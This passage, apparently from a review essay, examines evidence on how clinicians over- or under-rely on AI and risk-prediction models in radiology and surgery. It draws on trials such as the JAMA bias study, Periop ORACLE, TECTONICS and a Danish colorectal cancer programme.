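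*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These numbers overstate the harm, because the comparison is with correct suggestions, which probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The tool was also unusually likely to mislead them, because it was correct ten times and then wrong in 30% of cases.

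A trial published in *JAMA* the same year did measure accuracy without advice. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and decided what had caused it. Without advice, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also trained biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and these lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

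This trial is closer to the surgical problem than the mammogram experiment is, because its biased models were wrong in a consistent way for one kind of patient. A surgical model that underestimates risk for one group, as in the Californian bowel cancer data, would make the same kind of error.

In a 2026 pilot study, how much an AI tool's errors harmed readers' accuracy depended on the kind of error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. The tool missed 14 cancers. Readers typically found 71% of these (about ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less closely at these images when the tool had marked nothing suspicious.

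False alarms did not do the same harm. Among 14 healthy women whose mammograms the tool had wrongly marked, the share whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. A plausible explanation is that readers can look again at a marked area and reject the mark, whereas a missing mark gives them nothing to check. The study had only ten readers, and the tool was wrong on nearly half the images, so the exact numbers will not apply to ordinary screening, but the difference between the two kinds of error is large.

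The harm is sometimes smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was incorrect.

### Following advice too little

Other experiments suggest that clinicians give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

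The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident radiologists less accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

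Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, the harm comes from this second mistake, because it counts the same evidence twice. The first mistake alone can't make AI assistance harmful, since a clinician who moves only part of the way towards good evidence still ends up better off.

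Surgeons could also easily count a risk factor twice. Suppose patients having a certain operation have a 10% risk of complications, or odds of 1 to 9, and kidney disease triples the odds. A patient with kidney disease then has odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% risk, and a model that includes kidney disease as a predictor correctly gives that figure. If the surgeon triples the odds again because of her kidney disease, the estimate rises to 9 to 9, or 50%. To avoid this, surgeons need to know which facts the model has already used, so that they adjust its prediction only for other facts, such as a difficulty walking that isn't in the patient's records.

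These results are consistent with the mammogram experiments, because a clinician can give advice too little weight across hundreds of cases and still be misled when it is wrong. The design also matters. Radiologists in the 2023 mammogram experiment saw a single suggested category right after ten correct ones, while those in the X-ray experiment saw probabilities from a real model.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly. That might work for reading X-rays, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to operate, because that decision also depends on the patient's wishes and prospects without surgery.

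Doctors can also gain a lot from advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions about treatment and risk. They then consulted GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old, and could change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for physicians who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% for those who saw a Black woman with the same symptoms.

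The physicians were willing to take advice from AI. But the experiment used one patient's story and no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how often they would have followed a mistake. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. Goh and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which a language model alone diagnosed patients better than physicians who used it, which suggests that those physicians ignored some good advice.

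### Surgeons shown a risk estimate

In the main surgical experiment, Sacks and colleagues gave 779 surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain (*Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, 2016). Half of the surgeons, chosen at random, also saw estimates from the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator. All the surgeons estimated the risk of surgery and rated how likely they were to recommend it.

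The calculator changed the surgeons' estimates. For a patient with a blocked blood supply to the bowel, it gave a 25% risk of serious complications or death. Surgeons who had not seen this figure estimated 64.6% on average, and those who had seen it estimated 43.7%. For a patient with appendicitis, the calculator gave 5%, and the two averages were 24.4% and 13.4%. In both cases, seeing the calculator's figure moved the average estimate slightly more than halfway to it. But both groups were equally likely to recommend an operation, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale.

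A more recent experiment with cancer surgeons had a similar result. In *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*, 333 urologists judged six cases of prostate, kidney or bladder cancer in 2022. One group saw risk estimates as numbers, one saw them in a specially designed chart, and one saw none. The share who favoured surgery ranged from 19% to 69% across cases but did not differ significantly between the groups. However, each group had just over 100 urologists, so a difference of around 10 percentage points in a single case could easily have gone undetected.

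The estimates did affect how the urologists would prepare some patients, including whether they asked for heart or lung checks before the operation. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, a follow-up from the same project, reports that risk data made the urologists' own numerical estimates more alike. It suggests that surgeons decide partly on their intuitive sense of the overall case.

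Another possible explanation is that surgeons' decisions depend more on the danger of not operating than on the risk of the operation. *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016) analysed four clinical cases and found that surgeons' views of the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. The perceived danger of not operating made the largest difference, 32.7 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for the perceived benefit of the operation. A surgeon who learns from a calculator that an operation is safer than expected may therefore have good reason not to change the recommendation, if the patient would probably recover without it.

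Real consultations may be similar. *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)* describes a pilot of an American risk tool in which only 1.5% of surgeons and other providers said that seeing the risks had affected the decision to operate, compared with 15.7% of patients. Self-reports are weak evidence, given that the knee clinicians denied being misled. But if the difference is real, a wrong estimate could influence the decision through the patient even when the surgeon disregards it.

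These experiments weren't designed to measure overreliance. The estimates came from existing tools, with no errors added deliberately, and the cases had no agreed right answer. The surgeons who moved their own estimates halfway towards the calculator's 25% had no way of checking it, and they might have moved just as far towards a wrong number. On the current evidence, a wrong estimate seems more likely to change how the patient is prepared and monitored than whether the surgeon operates.

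Evidence on surgeons and language models is also indirect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. The surgeons may have been too ready to accept reasoning that sounded right, but they were rating text, and no decision about a patient depended on their ratings.

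### Why a wrong probability is hard to notice

A radiologist who doubts a tool's suggestion can look at the image again, and a biopsy may later show whether the suggestion was right. A surgeon can't check a predicted risk in either of these ways. A patient with a predicted 10% risk of a complication may have one even if the prediction was right, and she would probably avoid one even if her true risk were 40%.

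A surgeon can detect an error in predicted risk only across many patients. Suppose the tool always predicts a 10% risk of complications for patients whose true risk is 20%. A surgeon who operates on 20 of them should expect four complications instead of two, but there is about a 21% chance of seeing two or fewer, which would make the predictions look accurate or even too high. To have an 80% chance of detecting the error, the surgeon would need to follow about 85 such patients. Surgeons therefore learn much less about the tool's mistakes from using it than radiologists learn about a mammogram reader's mistakes.

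Overreliance on a predicted probability is hard to measure because one patient's outcome can't show that the prediction was wrong. Researchers could instead alter the displayed risk, showing 8% where a well-calibrated model gives 20%, and measure how far surgeons follow it. If a surgeon first estimates 20%, sees 8% and settles on 14%, the estimate has moved halfway to the false number. The change matters most if it crosses a decision threshold. For example, if the hospital reserves intensive care beds for patients with a risk of 15% or more, this patient would no longer qualify for one.

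The eye-tracking results suggest that falsely low risk predictions may be more dangerous than falsely high ones. A high prediction gives the surgeon a reason to re-examine the patient, order tests or ask a colleague, any of which may expose the mistake, while a surgeon who sees a low prediction may not check further. The exception would be a surgeon who refuses to operate because of a falsely high prediction, since the patient then misses an operation that might have gone well. This is an inference from mammography that the surgical experiments above did not test.

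*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that when software shows a probability to two decimal places, it may seem more certain than the data justify. A model trained on 300 patients could have predicted anything from 10% to 80% for one person if it had been trained on a different sample, so even the first digit of its prediction may be mostly chance.

### Testing the proposed remedies

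American regulators have called for AI tools whose reasoning clinicians can see and check. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which highlights the areas that most influenced the model. In the *JAMA* trial, heatmaps showed that some biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the heatmaps hardly improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased models, which was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could have been chance.

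Explanations added little to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but the further increase was not significant.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study from Milan in which six radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, they followed the altered ones in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

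Radiologists followed wrong advice roughly half as often with heatmaps, but they always saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same examinations. By then they may have recognised some of the images, despite gaps of at least a month, or become more suspicious of the AI. Because the study had only six readers and a fixed order, it is much weaker evidence than the *JAMA* trial, which randomly assigned hundreds of clinicians to see explanations or not.

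Neither result applies directly to a surgical model, whose explanation would more likely be a list of influential predictors. A surgeon who reads that age and kidney function raised a patient's risk can check that those values are correct, but can't tell from the list whether the model exaggerates their effects because it was trained on too few patients.

The Milan researchers' data give little support for requiring clinicians to record their own judgement first, although the researchers suggest it for safer practice. Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation still changed a correct answer to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases, slightly below the 36.1% when the advice came first. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnosis. Recording a first estimate is still useful because it lets a hospital see how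 often the tool changes surgeons' minds and, after enough patients, whether the changes were improvements.

The evidence on training and warnings is mixed. Before the knee experiment, the researchers told clinicians how accurate the tool was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. The tool also displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis. The clinicians still made more mistakes in the low-confidence range, and they did worse with the tool than without it at scores between about 5% and 53%. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 paper on three experiments, found that warnings reduced how much people took on an AI's bias. The diseases, tissue samples and AI in those experiments were all fictitious, so participants had no medical knowledge to check the advice against.

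Showing the model's confidence did not prevent harm in the knee experiment, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse with the AI when its probabilities were uncertain. These results make it doubtful that showing a range, such as "12%, plausibly 5% to 25%", would be enough to protect patients from an unstable surgical model. Showing the range would at least be more honest than showing 12% alone, and the surgeon could see when it crosses a decision threshold.

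### Hiding the predictions most likely to mislead

If clinicians can't reliably reject bad predictions, software could withhold them. The Beijing team estimated that hiding the tool's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42% of the harmful changes of mind and lost only 3% of the helpful ones, but reduced total mistakes by just 9%. The team chose which scores to hide and tested the idea on the same readings, so even the 9% may be optimistic. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate model to decide which predictions to withhold, partly to protect groups of patients for whom the main model is less accurate.

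The Beijing estimate assumes that clinicians who see no prediction behave as if the tool didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and six with it. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the software replaced wrong scores with a message that the model was deferring to them. The results below cover only decisions about conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or withheld, and the same kind of decisions made without AI.

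| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores returned unneeded treatment to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians had to confirm they understood that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Many still seem to have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't, or to have concentrated on the conditions for which they saw a score. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients a missed treatment may be worse than an unneeded one.

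This was close to a best case for withholding scores, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Software in clinical use would have to make that choice without the true diagnoses. When the software withheld scores, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support tools before and by 13 points among the others. Experience with the tools might explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

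The result suggests a problem with the proposal by Thomassen and colleagues to withhold surgical predictions that rest on too few similar patients. The patients whose predictions are withheld will be unusual, and many will be at high risk. If the software shows figures for death and infection but leaves kidney injury blank, a surgeon may take the blank to mean that the kidneys are not a concern. A message such as "too few similar patients to estimate this risk; assess it yourself" might work better than a blank, but the clinicians in this experiment also had a message telling them to decide for themselves.

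### Loss of skill

The experiments so far lasted hours or weeks. Over years, clinicians who rely on a tool may lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some patients. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

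The doctors may have become less attentive when working without the software. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI could have differed between the two periods. The study also concerned a visual skill that doctors use many times a day. Estimating the risk of an operation is a different skill, and surgeons get much slower feedback on it.

Surgical writers have so far relied on argument, not data, to claim that using AI weakens clinicians' skills. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* says the danger is that a system replaces a trainee's reasoning instead of supporting it, and proposes removing the guidance to see whether the trainee still performs as well. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from an American surgical society, warns that surgeons may come to accept recommendations passively.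 A hospital could run the test for risk estimates by hiding the tool for a random sample of patients each year and comparing surgeons' own estimates with the outcomes.

Losing the skill matters because the tool may be unavailable or less accurate than the surgeon. Models drift out of calibration, and when that happens, a surgeon who no longer forms an independent estimate has nothing to compare with the tool's.

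### Which mistake costs more?

Some researchers and doctors think the concern about overreliance is misplaced, because ignoring good advice is a bigger problem than following bad advice. The knee experiment supports this view, since it found more than six helpful changes of mind for each harmful one. Radiologists also did no better on average when they used an AI that outperformed most of them, which suggests that they ignored good advice.

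Whether a tool does more good than harm depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a wrong output does. In the 2025 X-ray study, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, about 74% of the advice would have to be wrong before the tool did more harm than good. In the *JAMA* trial, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. A tool that behaved like the biased models for more than about 20% of patients, and like the standard model for the rest, would do net harm. These break-even points are rough, because they treat every mistake as equally serious and assume that clinicians would not become warier of a tool that was often wrong.

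When a surgical model has predicted risks accurately at the hospital where surgeons use it, underreliance may well do more harm than overreliance. Surgeons' own estimates for the same patient vary widely, and the 2016 experiment shows that they can differ greatly from those of a calculator based on millions of records. Overreliance is more likely to be the worse mistake when a model was trained on a few hundred patients and never tested elsewhere. A surgeon who ignores such a model's prediction may be making the better decision, and a campaign to increase its use would make care worse.

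## What happens when surgical teams are given predictions?

A prediction can improve care only if it adds to what clinicians already expect and they can act on it. *Predicting Complications After Spinal Surgery* (Kingwell, 2020) noted that there was little research on whether models affect surgeons' own risk estimates. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (Mevik, 2026) found 19 studies that had tested such tools prospectively. Eleven of them tested the same product, a monitor that warns of low blood pressure during an operation.

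### How good are clinicians' own estimates?

The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) describes a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Just before an operation, researchers texted the surgeon to ask whether the patient's risk of complications or death was lower than average, average or higher than average. The answers for 216 patients had an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting complications. The College's risk calculator had an AUROC of 0.83, with or without the surgeons' answers added.

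The calculator and the surgeons were not compared on equal terms. The calculator's AUROC of 0.83 came from 9,182 patients who had surgery over almost six years, and the surgeons' AUROC of 0.70 came from 216 patients in one year. If 15% of those 216 patients had a complication, the surgeons' true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.81. The surgeons also had only three possible answers, while the calculator could give any percentage. If the calculator had to sort patients into the same three groups, in the same proportions as the surgeons did, its AUROC would fall to about 0.76, assuming a 15% complication rate and bell-shaped risk scores. The answer format could therefore account for more than half of the gap.

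The surgeons had already used their judgement to decide whom to operate on and how before the text message arrived. Most of them were trauma and emergency surgeons, and experienced surgeons predicted better than trainees. So the study is fairly good evidence that a calculator based on millions of records ranks patients at least as well as a surgeon's quick impression, but weaker evidence about how it compares with a considered judgement in clinic.

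Mevik describes a study of 150 patients that compared surgeons' predictions with those of POTTER, the decision-tree tool for emergency surgery. POTTER had the higher AUROC for all four outcomes listed: death (0.88 against 0.84), ventilator dependence (0.93 against 0.83), pneumonia (0.84 against 0.75) and bleeding (0.83 against 0.74). The gap was smallest for death, which may be the outcome emergency surgeons think about most.

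Seeing predictions from a model that outperforms them doesn't necessarily make surgeons better at predicting. In an earlier test of MySurgeryRisk, 67 surgeons assessed 100 cases, saw the model's predictions and could then revise their assessments. Their accuracy did not change significantly.

### Intensive care predictions in Augsburg

Althammer, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Postoperative ICU Requirements*, examined 35,488 planned operations at University Hospital Augsburg in Germany. Before each operation, the surgical team predicted the level of care the patient would need afterwards, and an anaesthetist later reviewed this prediction. Surgeons had predicted intensive care for 38% of the 1,724 patients who went there, and anaesthetists for 57%. The researchers compared these figures with a sensitivity of 70% for machine learning.

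That 70% comes from one model, developed by Chiew and colleagues in Singapore. Elsewhere in the same paper, Althammer and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 50% for Chiew's work, which would put machine learning below the anaesthetists. Either number could be right, because sensitivity, the share of patients needing intensive care whom the model flags, depends on the cut-off. A cut-off low enough to flag every patient would give a sensitivity of 100%.

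When Augsburg's surgeons predicted that a patient would need intensive care, they were right 80% of the time, while the anaesthetists were right 53% of the time. The paper gives the Singapore model an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.28. If that score and the 70% sensitivity belong to the same cut-off, only about 18% of the model's flags were correct. The surgeons' F1 score was 0.53 and the anaesthetists' was 0.55, both well above the model's.

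But this result could also be an artefact of comparing two hospitals with different rates of intensive care. Suppose a model flags 70% of patients who need intensive care and 5% of those who don't. In a hospital where 1.5% of patients need it, 18% of the model's flags would be correct and its F1 would be 0.28. At Augsburg, where 4.9% of patients went to intensive care, 42% of the same model's flags would be correct and its F1 would be 0.52, almost the same as the surgeons'.

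Other differences make the comparison weaker still:

- Augsburg sends patients to intensive care after certain operations whatever their individual risk, and other hospitals have other rules.
- The booking system assumes ordinary care unless somebody changes the setting. Some of the surgeons' misses may be forms that nobody updated.
- A team that predicts intensive care will usually book a bed, and a patient with a booked bed is more likely to end up in it. This makes the clinicians' predictions look better than they were.
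- The anaesthetists usually knew what the surgeons had predicted.

Althammer and colleagues call the comparison illustrative, but they estimate that putting a model ahead of the clinicians could lead to as many as 1,309 more correct predictions of intensive care. This can't be a gain over the anaesthetists, who missed only 744 intensive-care patients. Finding out whether a model would help at Augsburg would require running it on Augsburg's patients, and preferably showing its output to half of the clinicians.

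### Periop ORACLE

Researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis ran a trial of a model's predictions in a control room from which anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists followed operations remotely. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan. Each time a clinician opened a patient's record during surgery, the software randomly showed or withheld the predictions for that review. The clinician then rated the patient's risk of death within 30 days, and of acute kidney injury within seven, on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

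The team trained the models with XGBoost, using a dataset of 84,455 patients from the same hospital. The models performed well by the standards of this field, with AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury in patients held back for testing. The display gave a percentage for each outcome and listed the predictors that contributed most. In focus groups beforehand, most clinicians had said that they would find confidence intervals overwhelming, which makes it harder to protect patients from unstable predictions by displaying a range.

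*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. Ninety-eight patients died and 450 had kidney injury.

| | Death | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' AUROC without the model | 0.780 | 0.688 |
| Clinicians' AUROC with the model | 0.793 | 0.734 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |
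| Agreement with the model, without seeing it | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Agreement with the model, after seeing it | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Seeing the predictions moved clinicians clearly towards them, but did not make the clinicians significantly more accurate.

The trial found no improvement, but it could have missed a useful effect, especially for kidney injury. Fritz and colleagues had decided in advance that the smallest gain worth having was 0.07, and both intervals include that value. They also based the sample size on the optimistic assumption that clinicians who saw the model's predictions would predict about as well as the model itself.

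The editorial *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* (Rohatgi and Mathur, 2026) attributes this to clinicians anchoring to their own predictions. Anchoring may be part of the explanation, but it fits poorly with the rise in agreement from 0.54 to 0.79 for kidney injury, which shows that these clinicians did change their predictions.

The models may also have performed worse in the trial than in the earlier test. A clinician who copied a model with an AUROC of 0.90 would lose only a little accuracy by converting percentages to a five-point scale. Even sorting the patients into two groups at a well-chosen cut-off would give an AUROC of about 0.82. The clinicians who saw the predictions agreed with them closely, yet their AUROC was only 0.73. Either the model had become less accurate, or the clinicians overruled it in just the cases where it was right. Close overall agreement makes the first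 explanation somewhat more likely, but most patients had no kidney injury, so the clinicians could have agreed with the model about them and still disagreed about the few who did.

A third possibility is that the clinicians and the model had much the same information. Both used the electronic record, and their assessments already agreed moderately before the clinicians saw any predictions. If clinicians counted the shared information twice, as Agarwal and colleagues found radiologists did, that could have cancelled some of the benefit.

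Finally, the trial measured only how well clinicians ranked patients. If they learned from the display that a "high" risk of death means 5% and not 30%, their AUROC would not change, but the knowledge might matter a great deal in a conversation about surgery.

### TECTONICS

Periop ORACLE took place inside TECTONICS, a much larger trial of the control room itself. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports on the larger trial, which covered 71,927 patients. Between July 2019 and January 2023, TECTONICS randomly assigned operating rooms to usual care or to support from the control room, whose staff could review a case, respond to automatic alerts and send advice to the anaesthetist in the room. The staff also had machine-learning forecasts of each patient's risk.

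The support made no detectable difference to patients' outcomes. Within 30 days, 630 of 35,302 patients in the supported group and 649 of 36,625 in the usual-care group had died, or 1.8% of each. Respiratory failure affected 3.2% of each group, and kidney injury affected 7.0% of the supported group and 7.1% of the usual-care group. Among intensive care patients whom staff had assessed for delirium, 32.6% in the supported group and 32.1% in the usual-care group had it.

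This result does not show whether prediction models help. The two groups differed in whether they had the whole service, so any effect would have come from the reviews, alerts and forecasts together. The forecasts also went to the remote staff, not to the person giving the anaesthetic. During the Periop ORACLE year, control-room staff worked without the display in half of the randomised reviews.

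The service also reached few patients. Staff reviewed a third of the supported cases, and alerts led to contact about only 2,044 patients, or 6%. If those patients had a 6% risk of death and the messages prevented a quarter of the deaths, which would be a remarkable success, about 31 lives would be saved and deaths in the whole supported group would fall by roughly 5%. Even TECTONICS, with more than 70,000 patients, could not have detected a reduction that small, because its 95% interval runs from a 13% reduction to a 16% increase.

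TECTONICS is evidence against the idea that adding a forecasting display to a busy control room will reduce a hospital's overall deaths. The St Louis hospital already had specialised anaesthetists and a clinic that assessed most patients before surgery, which left fewer problems for the control-room staff to catch. A hospital with fewer staff might benefit more, but nobody has shown this.

### Warnings with an obvious response

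A warning that blood pressure is about to fall is easier for an anaesthetist to act on than a predicted risk of kidney injury, because the anaesthetist can give fluid or a drug. The Hypotension Prediction Index, the product used in 11 of Mevik's 19 studies, gives this kind of warning. In one Dutch trial of 60 patients, the median time with low blood pressure was 8 minutes with the index and 33 minutes without it. Adverse events did not differ between the groups.

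*Machine learning augmented interventions in perioperative care*, a systematic review of randomised trials, found the same pattern. The index shortened periods of low blood pressure, and a monitor that estimates the body's response to pain lowered pain scores after surgery, but neither had a significant effect on other outcomes. Most such trials are far too small to detect a reduction in complications. The index's manufacturer also funded seven of the 11 studies in Mevik's review. The trials do show that clinicians will act on a machine's prediction when the response is simple and immediate.

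### CARES-ML in Singapore

Singapore General Hospital has gone further than most by making a prediction model part of routine care. Staff began using CARES-ML for all surgery in June 2023, according to a hospital magazine article, *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* (Goh, 2023). The tool predicts death within 30 days and an intensive care stay of more than 24 hours. It grew out of an earlier calculator, CARES. Goh mentions data from 100,000 of the hospital's patients but doesn't make clear which version was trained on them. Staff assess patients about ten days before surgery, which leaves time to treat problems such as anaemia in those at higher risk. Doctors can adjust the score up or down.

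The article's 83–86% "accuracy" figures for predicting death are probably AUROCs, since predicting that every patient will survive would be more accurate than that.

Two years later, between February and August 2025, researchers held 27 interviews about CARES-ML with nurses and clinicians at the hospital's pre-admission centre (Thai, 2026). The staff considered it promising for ambiguous cases but saw little added value in routine ones. They didn't know exactly what a given risk level required them to do, or who was responsible for doing it. They also couldn't see what went into the score and had little evidence that using it improved outcomes, and for many it had become a procedure to complete.

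This may be a reasonable response, although it looks like underreliance. Ignoring a tool does no harm when it only confirms what an experienced nurse already expects. But staff who consult the score only when they feel unsure will miss patients whose cases seem routine but aren't, and interviews can't show how many such patients there are.

SingHealth's trial, *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care (IMAGINATIVE)*, should give better evidence. According to its registry entry, it will randomise 9,200 patients having elective surgery. Clinicians will see the calculated risk for half of them and assess the rest as usual, without it. In 2023 the hospital expected findings by 2026. A 2026 copy of the registry entry still listed the trial as "not yet enrolling", although such entries are often updated late.

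The interviews help show two weaknesses in the trial's design. Clinicians who have used CARES-ML for years may apply what they learned from it to patients in the control group. If staff still don't know what to do with a high score, the trial could also find no benefit even if the model is accurate. A negative result would then reflect the hospital's instructions as much as the predictions.

### The Danish programme

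The most encouraging results come from Zealand University Hospital in Denmark, where the main purpose of the predictions was to guide each patient's care. The bowel cancer model described earlier assigns each patient to one of four care packages according to their risk of death within a year (below 1%, 1–5%, 5–15% or above 15%). Low-risk patients follow the standard recovery programme. High-risk patients may wait two to four weeks longer for surgery while staff work to improve their fitness and nutrition and treat anaemia.

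Rosen and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) reports that the team tested the model on 806 patients and then used it to plan care for 194. Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of patients in the new programme and 28.0% of those given standard care. Medical complications of any kind fell from 37.3% to 23.7%. The University of Copenhagen adds that readmissions fell by 35% and that the programme could save about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

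If the 806 patients were the comparison group, the difference in severe complications is 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 15, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the patients were not randomised. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response* describes the study as a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at the hospital over the same period could explain some or all of the difference.

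The harder problem is that the model and the care packages were introduced at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that the design therefore can't separate their effects. Exercise, better nutrition and treatment for anaemia might have helped just as much if surgeons had chosen the patients without the model.

There is some evidence that surgical teams would often choose the same risk group as a model without seeing its prediction. *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simulation in which teams at four hospitals held mock cancer conferences about 24 real patients. Each team discussed some patients with the model's risk group and others without it. The teams chose the same group as the model in 77 of 96 decisions. They chose a different group in 12 of the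 48 decisions where they could see the model's answer and in 7 of the 48 where they couldn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the teams were deferring to the model.

One case shows how a team might begin to defer to a model. The model put a woman with a bleeding tumour in the highest-risk group, partly because of her severe anaemia and poor physical condition. Many in the room began to doubt whether to operate, until a surgeon said, "But she is bleeding!" The tumour was causing the anaemia, and removing it was the best way to make her stronger. Her high risk was a reason to prepare her carefully, but it did not show how she would fare without surgery. The surgeon's objection changed the discussion, which is an argument for making such decisions in a group.

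Some participants worried that they would question the model less as they got used to it, and that high predicted risks would lead to too little surgery. Most were still enthusiastic, largely because they expected care to depend less on which surgeon treated the patient. However, the participants had chosen to take part, and one of the study's authors is a founder and shareholder of the company that sells the software.

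A randomised trial is now testing the model's effect separately from that of the packages. In *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, from Zealand University Hospital, surgeons at seven Danish hospitals will assign 1,200 patients to the same four packages, with the model's help for half of them and by their own judgement alone for the rest. The decision to operate comes before randomisation, so a high predicted risk can't prevent anyone from having surgery. Tundra Space's trial listing, *AI-Driven Personalized Perioperative Management in Colorectal Cancer*, gives a start date of October 2025 and a planned completion date of February 2028.

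This is the right comparison, but the main aim has changed to saving money without making outcomes worse. The researchers assumed that surgeons working alone put too many patients in the expensive groups, and they chose the sample size to detect a saving of about $95 per patient. With 600 patients in each arm and a severe complication rate near 19%, the trial will measure the difference in complications only to within four or five percentage points, so it could miss a modest harm from giving some patients less preparation.

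### Were clinicians relying on the models too much or too little?

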